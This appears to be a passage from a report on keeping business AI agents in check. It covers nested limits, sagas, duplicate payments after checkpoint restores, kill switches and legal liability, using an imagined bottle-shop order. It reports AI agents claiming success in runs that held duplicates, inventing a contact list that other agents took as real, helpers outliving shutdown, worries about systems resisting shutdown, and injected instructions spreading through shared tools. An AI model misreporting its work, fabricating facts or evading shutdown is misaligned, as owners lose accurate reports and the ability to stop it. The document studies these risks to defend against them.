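| Rules in the agent's prompt | 98% | 2% |
| Minimum price only | 42% | 50% |
| Allow or block | 0% | 62% |
| OCL without repairs | 0% | 60% |
| Full OCL | 0% | 94% |

The minimum price is a single-action control, and it missed violations unrelated to price. Blocking prevented every violation that the rules covered, but over a third of the negotiations then ended without a valid deal. Most of the improvement came from OCL's repairs. For example, if the agent offered $85, OCL changed the offer to $90 and the negotiation continued.

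This repair is easy because prices can be ranked, so software can find the nearest acceptable one. It would also work for the bottle order. With a maximum of 25 cases, OCL would reduce the order from 480 cases to 25, only five more than the shop needed. But the agent might then place more orders to reach 480, so the check would also need to track the total ordered. Software couldn't calculate the nearest acceptable version of a storage contract, so a person would have to decide.

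OCL can take a task's history into account, but the repairs in this test compared single offers with fixed limits. It can enforce only the rules it has, so the company must foresee each kind of violation or refer unfamiliar actions to a person. The test covered only one type of negotiation. The rules also reduced the seller's average reward with GPT-5.4 by about a third. Shi and colleagues argue that violations had inflated the earlier average, but they also found that the fixed limits slightly reduced good results in some markets with thin margins.

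### Nested limits around the agent

Some limits work without any understanding of what the agent is trying to do. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a set of nested limits in which each layer restricts what the layers inside it can do. The bottle shop could set them up like this, from the innermost layer outward:

1. The agent's programs run in a sandbox, a closed environment separate from the rest of the computer.
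2. The agent can read the pricing code but can't change it.
3. It can connect only to the supplier's site and a mail service that accepts approved addresses.
4. It can make at most 100 calls to outside services a day.
5. It can spend at most $3,000 a month.

The limits on calls and spending apply to the total across a whole sequence of actions, so an agent can't get around them by splitting a payment. The file and network limits apply to each action separately, but they cover every program the agent might write, including ones nobody foresaw.

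Nested limits are weak against harmful actions that use few resources. An agent can accept a bad contract with one email to an approved address, without touching a file or spending any money. The limits also block useful work, such as contacting a new supplier when the usual one has no stock. Huang and Zhou say the central challenge is finding the tightest limits that still let the agent do its job, but they don't report how much work such limits prevent.

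A company must also decide what happens when an agent reaches a limit. Wang and Saxena studied this in a simulated stock market with hundreds of AI traders. When a rule forced agents to sell their shares after a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 price shocks, because each round of sales pushed other agents past their own limits. Stopping the agents from trading instead avoided this. Likewise, if the bottle agent uses up its budget, software should pause it and call the owner, not let it cut prices to raise cash.

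Stopping agents also prevents some useful work. In a calm market, an automatic halt triggered by sudden price moves interrupted one model's agents 2.4 times an hour, or 1.5 times with a looser setting.

The table applies the three approaches to the bottle example. The middle column uses PROVISO's rule as written, and the last uses the five limits above.

| Mistaken action | Typed bottle tool | Check of what the owner authorised | Nested limits |
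|---|---|---|---|
| Order for 480 cases | Prevented | Passes | Passes, since ordering is not yet spending |
| Deposit of $14,400 | No such order to pay for | Passes if she authorised payment | Blocked |
| Storage contract | No tool | Blocked | Blocked if the storage company's address is not approved |
| 20% price cut | No tool | Blocked | Blocked |

### Existing controls protect only the agents that use them

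Companies can use existing controls for some of these checks. Wang and Saxena's survey compared agents in seven domains and found that payments and healthcare had the most mature controls, developed over decades for human users. Agents get the protection of those controls if they call them, but get none of it if they replace them with instructions in a prompt.

They also rated how far safety in each domain depends on the model alone. Five of the domains are shown here.

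| Domain | Controls outside the model | Dependence on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Payments and commerce | Transaction limits, authentication, fraud scoring | Low |
| Healthcare | Dose checks, review by a pharmacist | Medium |
| Law | A lawyer's signature and duty to verify | Medium |
| Software | Code review, sandboxes, narrow tokens | High |
| Trading | Pre-trade controls and kill switches | High |

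These ratings are judgements based on published work, not measurements. Trading scores badly because none of the 15 academic designs in the survey describes a full set of limits outside the model. But none of the seven designs with public code can place an order. If a US firm connected one to a broker, its orders would still be subject to the broker's pre-trade controls.

In the OCL experiment, 98% of negotiations still had violations when the rules were written into the seller's prompt, but none did when software enforced them.

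Existing controls cover a general business agent unevenly because it works in several domains. The bottle shop's bank would check the deposit, but the bank's fraud system would probably treat it as a normal payment to a known supplier. The price cut would go through code review only if the shop did code reviews, and many small shops don't because the owner makes such changes herself.

### How short should the list be?

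A company can put every action through some check if it refuses or holds whatever it has no rule for. Huang and Zhou describe an approval gate that works this way. Software blocks actions on a forbidden list, allows those on a safe list and sends everything else to a person. The person then judges the actions nobody foresaw, but only those that go through the gate.

But people who see too many requests start to approve them without reading them. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* recommends matching the amount of human review to the risk of each use. Pan and Hou's results suggest that this can work, since about 55% of their tasks needed only the lightest checks and 15% needed the full set.

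Limiting an agent to a short list of typed tools puts a company in largely the same position as in trading, where a few numeric limits can contain most mistakes. But it also removes much of the reason to use a general agent. If the only tool orders up to 600 bottles a month from one supplier, ordinary software could do the job with a stock count and a reorder rule. The agent is worth using when the supplier runs out, the delivery arrives damaged or a customer asks for something unusual, but a short list fails in those cases.

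The bottle shop could combine the two by letting the agent use typed tools for routine work and save everything else as a draft for the owner to review. Suppose the agent takes 200 actions a week and each draft takes her three minutes to review. If the tools cover 90% of the actions, she spends an hour a week reviewing the other 20. If they cover only half, she spends five hours, and it may be better for her to write some of the emails herself.

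## Can the damage be undone?

Some mistakes will get past every check, and companies already have to reverse them. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a business survey in which 79% of respondents had reversed an agent's action and 42% reported losing revenue to agents' failures.

In automated planning research, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the earlier state, as *POLAR* (2026) explains. Few business actions fully meet this definition, and the table sorts them by how close they come.

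| Degree | Example | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | Cancelling a share order that nobody has filled | A record of the order |
| Restored from a copy | Recovering a deleted database from separate backups, as PocketOS eventually did | The outage, and the loss of any changes since the last copy |
| Offset by a compensating action | Refunding a charge | Both payments on record, plus fees and delay |
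| Not reversible | Disclosing a secret, making a final payment, using up goods | All the harm, unless someone agrees to make up for it or a court orders it |

A compensating action is a new action, such as a refund, meant to offset one that nobody can erase. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) counts a double charge as a duplicate even after a refund, because the customer did pay twice.

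Actions also become harder to reverse over time. The bottle shop's owner can withdraw her agent's order freely before the supplier reads it. Once the supplier has packed 480 cases, she needs its consent to cancel, and once she has sold the bottles, she can't return them.

### Sagas

In the 1980s, database researchers developed a way to offset a whole chain of actions. A transaction is a group of changes that a database makes either completely or not at all. A long transaction can delay shorter ones by tying up the data they need. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, each with a compensating transaction that offsets it. The database then guarantees to either finish the whole sequence or compensate for the part it has completed.

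Suppose steps T₁, T₂ and T₃ succeed and T₄ fails. The database runs the compensating steps C₃, C₂ and C₁, so the full history is:

T₁, T₂, T₃, C₃, C₂, C₁

The order is reversed because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents. In its example, an agent books a flight and a hotel but can't get a car. RAC logs every tool call and pairs each booking tool with a cancellation tool. It first retries the car booking, then looks for an alternative. If both fail, it cancels the hotel and the flight, using the confirmation numbers in the log.

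*SagaLLM* (2025) also uses compensating steps, but Perera and colleagues object that it relies on a language model to identify them, which may make them up. In their tests on complex problems, recovery methods based on language models used at least 1.5 times as much time and as many tokens as RAC.

### The bottle order in reverse

Suppose the bottle shop's owner discovers the order for 480 cases and its consequences after a week, and everyone cooperates. The supplier reduces the order to 20 cases for a fee of 5% of the cancelled part, and the storage company keeps only the first month's rent.

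| Step, latest first | Compensating step | Who must agree | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price cut | Restore the old code | Nobody | $6,000 in revenue already forgone |
| Storage contract | End it early | Storage company | $1,000 |
| Deposit of $14,400 | Refund $11,040 | Supplier | None beyond the fee below |
| Order for 480 cases | Reduce it to 20 | Supplier | $2,760 |

The supplier keeps its fee and the $600 deposit on the remaining 20 cases. The mistake has still cost the shop $9,760.

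Following the reverse order strictly would also be risky. If the owner ended the storage contract and the supplier then refused to reduce the order, 480 cases would arrive and she would have no place to store them. She should restore the prices immediately, settle with the supplier, and only then give up the storage. A saga's reverse order is safe when each compensating step is sure to work, but the owner can be sure only of restoring the prices, because that step runs in her own code.

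### Where compensation fails

A database can guarantee compensating steps because it controls the data, but the supplier and the storage company can refuse to cooperate or ask for more money than reversing the mistake is worth.

Other people may also have acted on the change. In a saga, other users can see the result of each step as soon as it finishes. The shop's customers have bought goods at 20% off, and restoring the code doesn't cancel those sales. Perera and colleagues describe the same problem among agents, where one agent's data may have led another to take actions that are no longer valid.

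If RAC can't find a compensating step for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects, which Perera and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. This is reasonable for a search tool, but an email that accepts a contract has a large effect and no matching "cancel" tool. If a compensating step exists but fails, RAC reports the error to the user.

For the bottle shop, the biggest problem is that a saga starts compensating only when a step fails. The supplier accepted the order, the bank paid the deposit and the storage company signed the contract, so every step succeeded. RAC can also respond to errors of meaning, but a developer has to describe them in advance.

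### Why restoring an agent can repeat a payment

Many agent frameworks save checkpoints, which are partial copies of an agent's state that let it resume after a crash. Rolling back to a checkpoint doesn't change anything outside the agent. If an agent pays an invoice and crashes before the next checkpoint, the restored agent has no record of the payment and may pay again. Wang and colleagues, who traced errors through 95 failed runs, cite two studies of this danger.

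*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that sent money through a simulated bank. The bank rejected any transfer whose reference number it had already seen. The agent paid twice in all 10 trials in which it was restored to a point before the transfer, and in none of the 10 trials without a restore.

The bank's check failed because the restored agent generated the request again with a new reference number, so the bank received what looked like two separate transfers. Zheng and colleagues note that a model's output can vary like this even at its least random setting, because of small rounding differences in the hardware.

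A restored agent may also still have a one-time approval it has already used. A service that checked only the approval's signature accepted it again in both trials, while a service that kept a list of used approvals refused it.

These trials were few and used only one model, Qwen3-32B, so they show how the failure happens but not how common it is. Zheng and colleagues also found user reports of repeated tool calls or related problems in 12 agent frameworks, including repeated emails and charges.

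In the other study, Wu and colleagues tested whether changing the order of acting and recording would help. They built 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed outside resources, and interrupted each one between the action and the record of it.

- If the agent acted first, the payment went through without a record, and the restored agent could pay again. Recovery failed in 90 workflows.
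- If the agent recorded first, the record showed a payment that had never happened, and the restored agent could skip it. Recovery failed in 93 workflows.

The failure rates are so high because Wu and colleagues interrupted every workflow at the worst moment. They also ran 1,735 tests under more ordinary conditions, restoring each agent from a randomly chosen checkpoint. The agent lost the record of an outside effect in 40 of these tests (2.3%). Most of the tasks involved only local files or simulated environments, so the rate could be higher for an agent that frequently makes payments and sends emails.

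Few researchers have studied recovery. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) covers 435 works on agents' memory and state, and only 27 of them offer a way to roll back.

### Unique request identifiers

A service can prevent repeated payments if each request carries a unique identifier, which engineers call an idempotency key. It works as follows:

1. Before paying an invoice, the agent's software creates an identifier and saves it where a rollback won't erase it.
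2. The payment service makes the payment and stores the identifier with the result.
3. If the same identifier arrives again, the service returns the stored result without paying a second time.

Identifiers also help when a payment succeeds but the confirmation gets lost. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) simulated this with two small Llama models. Retrying without identifiers repeated the action in 53% of trials. Attaching them prevented all repeats in the workflows where the services recognised them, but reduced the overall rate only to 45% because that was just three of the 12 workflows.

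An agent could instead check whether the payment went through before it tries again. Li tested this with nine recent models in experiments totalling 25,930 runs. When told to do everything exactly once, the six strongest models repeated only 0.5% of actions whose confirmation was lost, but 56% when the original request was slow. In those cases, the agent checked, found no payment and sent another request, and then both went through.

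Li proves that checking can't solve this unless the delay has a known limit. Until a slow request arrives, it can't be told apart from a lost one, so an agent that always resends lost requests will also resend some slow ones. In a test with delays of 40 seconds to two hours, the action happened exactly once in 84% of runs when the agent waited up to an hour before checking, and in 92% when it used identifiers without waiting.

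In Li's main comparison, letting every service accept identifiers cut the rate of duplicates from 28% to 4%. Agents caused the remaining duplicates by leaving out the identifier the first time or changing it when they retried. Ordinary code should therefore create and store the identifier, so the model can't change it. The owner can't rely on the agent to tell her about a duplicate, because agents reported success in 90% of the runs that had one.

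Identifiers prevent only repetition. A supplier that receives an order for 480 cases with a valid identifier will deliver 480 cases exactly once.

### A US rule for mistaken orders

The law sometimes lets a buyer withdraw from a mistaken order without the seller's consent. In the United States, 49 states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA). Its section 10(2) lets an individual avoid the effect of an error in an automated transaction if all of these conditions hold:

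- The individual made the error while dealing with another party's automated system.
- The system gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct the error.
- On learning of the error, she promptly tells the other party that she didn't intend to be bound.
- She takes reasonable steps to return what she received, or destroys it if the other party tells her to.
- She hasn't used it or benefited from it.

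Stern and Greenwood argue in *From Fine Print to Machine Code* that customers have a right to reverse a shopping agent's mistaken purchase if the agent gave them no way to prevent or correct the error. Sellers can't remove this right in their terms. The paper advises providers to let customers review each transaction before it becomes final.

The rule fits less well when the agent works for the buyer. In the bottle example, the agent made the error, not the owner, and the supplier's site may have shown the quantity on a confirmation page. The rule also protects only individuals, so it wouldn't help the shop if it were a company. Stern and Greenwood say the legal effects of such errors are largely untested.

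Another part of UETA applies when the two sides have agreed on a security procedure. Suppose the supplier had promised to phone the shop about any order above $10,000 but didn't. The shop might then be able to cancel the order if it had followed its own part of the procedure and the call would have revealed the error.

The owner could also rely on the general law of mistake. As Stern and Greenwood summarise it, one party's mistake can release her from a contract if it concerned a basic assumption, made the deal significantly worse for her, and wasn't a risk she had accepted. The other party must also have had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract must be extremely unfair. An order 24 times the usual size may have given the supplier reason to know. It is less clear whether people who use an agent accept the risk of its mistakes.

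### Card payments, bank transfers and stablecoins

A payer can sometimes get money back through the payment system instead. The table compares the main US rules for a repeated payment and for the deposit on the bottle order. ACH is the network for routine transfers between US banks. A stablecoin is a digital token meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar.

| Method | How the money can come back | Repeated payment | Bottle deposit |
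|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | The card issuer can take it back from the seller's bank after a dispute | Strong claim | Weak claim if the supplier delivers what the agent ordered |
| ACH transfer | The sender can start a reversal within five banking days for certain errors, such as a duplicate or a wrong amount | Covered, if the money is still there | Not covered, because the payee and amount match the invoice |
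| Wire transfer | After the recipient's bank accepts it, that bank must normally agree to cancel, and only for a few kinds of error | Possible | Very unlikely |
| Stablecoin | The recipient can send it back | Depends on the recipient | Depends on the recipient |

Consumers have a legal right to dispute credit card billing errors within 60 days of the statement. Businesses depend more on the card networks' own rules. Some stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, but that doesn't return them to the payer.

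These rules cover a duplicate payment by a restored agent much better than a payment for something the shop didn't need. Protection against unauthorised payments may not help either, because the owner gave the agent access to her account, so a bank could treat its payments as hers. Recovering the deposit wouldn't cancel the order.

The owner can plan for these differences. She could require the agent to pay new suppliers by card and allow stablecoins only for amounts she can afford to lose.

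## Who can stop a failure that spans several companies, and who pays for it?

After an agent deleted PocketOS's database, the company's founder could switch the agent off, but only Railway could restore the data. The car-rental firms that had lost their bookings could do neither. When a failure spreads across companies, both the power to stop it and the losses are often split among them like this.

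### One company, shared rules or neither

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum rules that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation runs all the agents. Under federated governance, several organisations run their own agents and follow common rules that they agree among themselves or accept from a marketplace. In open environments, agents interact with unfamiliar agents, and no common rules bind them.

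A company chooses its tier when it decides where to deploy its agents, but it can change tier without noticing. For example, a customer-service agent built for human customers is no longer under singular governance once a customer sends their own agent to deal with it.

| Tier | Who can halt an agent | Who can see the whole chain | What lies beyond reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | The organisation | The organisation, if it logs every step | Promises already made to outsiders |
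| Federated governance | Each organisation can halt its own, and a marketplace can suspend members' agents | Nobody, unless the members join up their records | The inner workings of other members' agents, and deals already closed |
| Open environment | Each organisation can halt only its own | Nobody | Unknown agents, and errors spreading through shared tools |

A company that runs all its agents still needs a switch that can stop all of them. Some agents start others to do part of a job, and these helpers may keep running after the company stops the agent that created them. Reid and colleagues recommend passing the shutdown signal down to every helper and making helpers expire after a set time. Supervisors also need the authority to stop agents and withdraw their tools. Without it, they can approve actions but can't intervene.

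Someone also has to decide to use the switch. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Claude Sonnet then created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list was real. People repeatedly told the agents that the list didn't exist, but four of them searched for it for four days, until someone stepped in to stop them.

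Good logs let a company reconstruct such a chain afterwards, but the company may still not find a culprit. Sometimes the harm comes from a combination of many reasonable actions, none of which was decisive.

### A deal under shared rules

Reid and colleagues use an invented purchase to show what changes when a second company is involved. A buyer authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware in an online marketplace. The negotiation takes several days, and partway through, the buyer realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it. But the agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit.

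The buyer can stop its agent at any time, but this doesn't cancel the deal, because the seller may already be setting stock aside. The buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process, which moves at human speed. The marketplace could have prevented the problem by having both agents confirm the terms before closing, or by giving the companies a cooling-off period.

An investigator would need records from both companies to find out what went wrong. Reid and colleagues propose a shared identity system that links each agent to its owner, and a common log that reveals any tampering. Each company would sign the records of its own agents' actions. A signature commits the company to its account but doesn't prove that the account is true.

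A marketplace can also watch for patterns that no single member would notice, such as many sellers' agents raising prices together, and suspend the agents involved. It can do this only for activity on its own platform.

### Dealing with strangers

The bottle shop's agent mostly works in an open environment. The shop's supplier and the storage company have not agreed on common rules for agents, and neither can see the other's contract with the shop. The owner can stop her agent, but she would have to contact each company separately to stop what it has already started.

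A company that blocks a troublesome agent may soon encounter it again under another name. Reid and colleagues report that on Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 human owners.

Shared tools can spread an error or attack among companies that have never dealt with each other. If an attacker hides instructions in the output of a popular data service, agents at dozens of companies may act on them within hours. The operator can shut down the service but can't stop agents that have already read the instructions or passed them on.

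Reid and colleagues conclude that no single operator could halt such a cascade. Several platforms would have to act together, but they have no forum for arranging this. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it ordered a halt that interrupted other companies' business.

### Market-wide halts

Financial regulators have more experience stopping many companies at once. A circuit breaker pauses trading across a market, usually after a sharp price move, whereas the kill function in EU trading rules cancels one firm's unfilled orders.

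At a European Central Bank forum on 30 June 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, asked whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models cause a "market meltdown" (Breeden 2026, *Agents of change*). She presented this as a question for research, not a plan. The Bank of England is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to simulate how agents' design might make them all trade the same way.

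Breeden's switch would stop trading, but not purchases or contracts. For agents that shop, she is concerned about how users give consent, how companies settle disputes, who is liable for mistaken payments, and whether competing systems will work together. She also doubts that a person can realistically check everything agents do.

Economist Tobias Adrian, who spoke at the same forum, warns in *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* (2026) that circuit breakers and kill switches "may be less effective" in private or fragmented markets, which may lack the safeguards of an exchange. His warning about finance seems to apply even more strongly to ordinary commerce. An exchange can stop all trading in a share on its own system, but no exchange connects the bottle order, the storage contract and the price cut.

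A market-wide pause could still help where the harm comes from many agents buying and selling in the same way. Reid and colleagues imagine shopping agents that all switch to the cheapest energy company. The extra demand pushes up its price, so the agents all move to the next company, and the cycle repeats. A compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the switch would slow this cycle, but it would not help with a single bad contract.

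### Control through wallets

Payments pass through fewer companies than contracts or code do. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a September 2025 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Denton argues that this makes payments a good place to control agents. Banks and card networks can detect, measure and refuse payments, as they already do to enforce sanctions. The post gives Denton's own views, not the Bank's policy.

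Denton suggests registering the wallets that agents control, limiting how much agents can spend and on what, and flagging unusual payments. In high-risk situations, authorities could cut agents off from payments altogether, which would act as a kill switch. They could later relax these rules if the fears behind them proved exaggerated.

The table applies these ideas, and a trading halt, to the bottle order, its $14,400 deposit and the agent's later mistakes.

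| Measure | Deposit | Order and storage contract | Price cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide trading halt | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Registered wallet | Passes, with the owner on record | No effect | No effect |
| Cap of $3,000 a month | Blocked | Remain in force | No effect |
| Stock purchases only | Passes | Rent blocked, but both remain in force | No effect |
| Flag on unusual payments | Held for review | Remain in force, but the owner may discover the order | Found only if she investigates further |
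| Wallet cut off | Blocked | Remain in force, with later payments blocked too | No effect |

Flagging looks the most useful for this kind of mistake, even though a cap is stricter. A deposit 24 times the usual size gives the owner a reason to look at the order behind it, and she may still have time to renegotiate. A refused payment could help in the same way if someone tells her about it, but if only the agent receives the refusal, it may ask the supplier for credit.

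Denton argues that AI systems can't act on a meaningful scale without access to money. His argument is more convincing for the systems that worry him most, which might resist shutdown and buy computing power or hire human helpers. An ordinary business agent can do serious damage without paying anyone, as the deletion at PocketOS showed.

Cryptocurrency is another gap, because an agent could hold it outside the banking system. Denton expects authorities to retain some control where people exchange it for ordinary money, but they could not use that control to stop a payment that stays in cryptocurrency.

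### The harm a halt can do

A kill switch can itself cause harm by blocking payments that people depend on. If a payment company cut off the bottle shop's agent, the shop might miss a correct payment to another supplier and so breach a second contract that the agent had handled properly.

The problem grows with the number of companies affected. If 10,000 shops used the same agent and a faulty update was about to cost 100 of them $15,000 each, freezing every wallet would prevent $1.5 million in losses. But if the other 9,900 shops each made five $200 payments a day, the freeze would also delay $9.9 million in valid payments daily. A one-day freeze would be worthwhile only if the delay cost those shops less than about 15% of the money held up.

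Registration could make a halt less harmful by showing which wallets use the faulty version, so that the payment company could halt only those. Companies would also need another way to make urgent payments. On cyber attacks, Breeden similarly asks whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions during a disruption, as in a Ukrainian programme launched in 2022.

The law, not any of these halts, determines who pays for damage already done. It has separate rules for contracts, payments, computer access and employment, and a single agent task can fall under all of them.

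### When does an agent bind its owner?

In the law of agency, an agent is a person or company that acts for someone else, the principal. An agent can bind the principal mainly through actual or apparent authority. Actual authority is power that the principal has given the agent, directly or by implication. Apparent authority arises when the principal's words or conduct lead the other side to reasonably believe that the agent may make the deal.

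Because of apparent authority, an internal limit may not protect a company. A purchasing manager with a $5,000 limit might order $57,600 of bottles from a supplier who doesn't know about the limit. If her job makes such an order look normal, the company will probably have to honour it, though it may have a claim against her. The company can also be bound if it approves the deal afterwards, for example by keeping the bottles once it knows what happened.

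An AI agent isn't a legal person, so these rules don't apply to it directly. US law generally treats it as a tool of whoever uses it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act recognises contracts made between two programs even if no person reviewed the terms, so the bottle shop's owner can't escape the order just by showing that she never saw it. The same act's error rule can sometimes release an individual buyer. The pending AI AGENT Act leaves this area of law unsettled.

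Courts might still borrow from agency law and ask what the supplier could reasonably believe. A signed mandate would then help the owner in a way that a private limit wouldn't. A supplier that had received a mandate for at most $3,000 could hardly claim it thought the agent was free to order $57,600 of bottles.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A company may also have to pay for what its software tells people, even if the software makes no deal. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot said customers could claim the reduction up to 90 days after the ticket was issued. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the difference, but Air Canada refused because its actual policy didn't allow claims after travel.

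Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected the argument in February 2024. It found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Another page of the site stated the policy correctly, but the airline was still liable because customers had no reason to trust one page more than another. Air Canada had to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

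The Air Canada decision doesn't bind other courts, and the sum was small. But it rests on negligent misrepresentation, which requires that someone reasonably relied on a careless false statement and lost money as a result. A payment limit would not have helped Air Canada, because the chatbot caused the loss by making a false statement.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Laws against computer misuse raise the separate question of whose access counts when an agent enters a website. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity over the shopping assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser. Amazon's main claim relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the US law against unauthorised access to computers.

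A 2016 case that Facebook won against Power Ventures supported Amazon's position. In that case, the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that a platform may shut out a third party even if users have given that third party their passwords (Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026)). On 9 March 2026, a district court applied similar reasoning to Perplexity and ordered it to keep its assistant off Amazon (Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026)). The appeals court suspended the order before it took effect (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026)).

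On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. According to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the judges described the assistant as "a tool, not a person". On the facts before them, shoppers were using it on their own computers, so the shoppers, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could turn ordinary users of agents into criminals.

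Amazon asked the court to reconsider. The Software & Information Industry Association supported the request, arguing that the ruling created "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does (MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026)). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)). The case now returns to the district court, where Amazon can still pursue its claims.

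The ruling concerns only a temporary order and the meaning of "access". The judges left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, including for harm its assistant causes. The result might also be different for an agent that connects to Amazon from its provider's own servers. Eric Goldman, whose comments accompany McCarthy's article, expects courts to look closely at how much a provider does to help its users, without a clear rule to guide them.

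The judges also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with users. If the bottle shop's agent broke those terms, Amazon might act against the shop instead of the company that made the agent, and the shop could lose its account because of a feature it didn't design.

### Hiring

Employment law places most duties on the employer, however it recruits. In Project Vend, Claudius offered a security job at less than California's minimum wage. If someone had done the job, the employer would have owed them the legal minimum, even if they had agreed to less.

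The company that supplies the software may also be liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected job applicant brought a discrimination suit against Workday, whose software screens applications for many employers. In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed part of the case to proceed on the theory that employers had made Workday their legal agent by handing it part of their hiring. This early ruling didn't decide whether Workday had discriminated, but it shows that a software company's legal role can depend on whether its product rejects applicants or opens a web page.

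### One chain of errors, several bills

The bottle order could involve all these rules at once. The table shows further mistakes the agent makes while dealing with the 480 cases.

| What the agent does | Area of law | Main question | Who may bear the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders 480 cases | Contract | Did the supplier have reason to know it was a mistake? | The supplier if it did, otherwise probably the shop |
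| Pays the $14,400 deposit twice by card | Payments | Was the second charge a duplicate? | The supplier's bank, if the supplier has gone bankrupt |
| Hires someone for 40 hours at $10, where the minimum wage is $15 | Employment | How many hours did she work? | The shop, or the worker if she never claims the missing $200 |
| Tells a customer she can claim 20% back after a $500 purchase | Misrepresentation | Did she reasonably rely on this? | The shop if she did, otherwise the customer |
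| Sells spare bottles on a site that bans agents | Computer misuse and the site's terms | Who accessed the site? | The shop, if the site closes its account |

Each claim would probably go to a different place, such as a court, a card network, a labour agency or the site's own complaints team. The card network could return the second deposit without asking why the agent had ordered 480 cases, and the order would remain in force. Nobody in this process is responsible for tracing all five losses to the outdated note that started them.

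The owner might try to recover everything from the company that provides her agent, but such companies often limit their liability in their terms. Denton summarises several ways legal scholars have proposed to assign responsibility: treating the user as the principal, holding the developer liable for a defective product, or holding the platform that hosts the agent responsible. He mentions an OpenAI agent that spent $31 on a dozen eggs for a Washington Post journalist without asking him to confirm. Depending on the approach, either the journalist or OpenAI could have to pay for the eggs.

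New legislation may also cover only one kind of action. Breeden notes that the UK Treasury plans to consult on how payment services regulation should adapt to agents. Even if the resulting payment rules were good, other rules would have to cover the storage contract and the underpaid worker.

Companies that deal with each other regularly can settle more of this in advance. Reid and colleagues suggest shared rules that name an arbitrator, specify what evidence it will accept and set a period for cancelling large deals. A marketplace could use such rules to divide the cost of the bottle order between the shop and the supplier. The rules wouldn't bind the worker or the customer, who never agreed to them.
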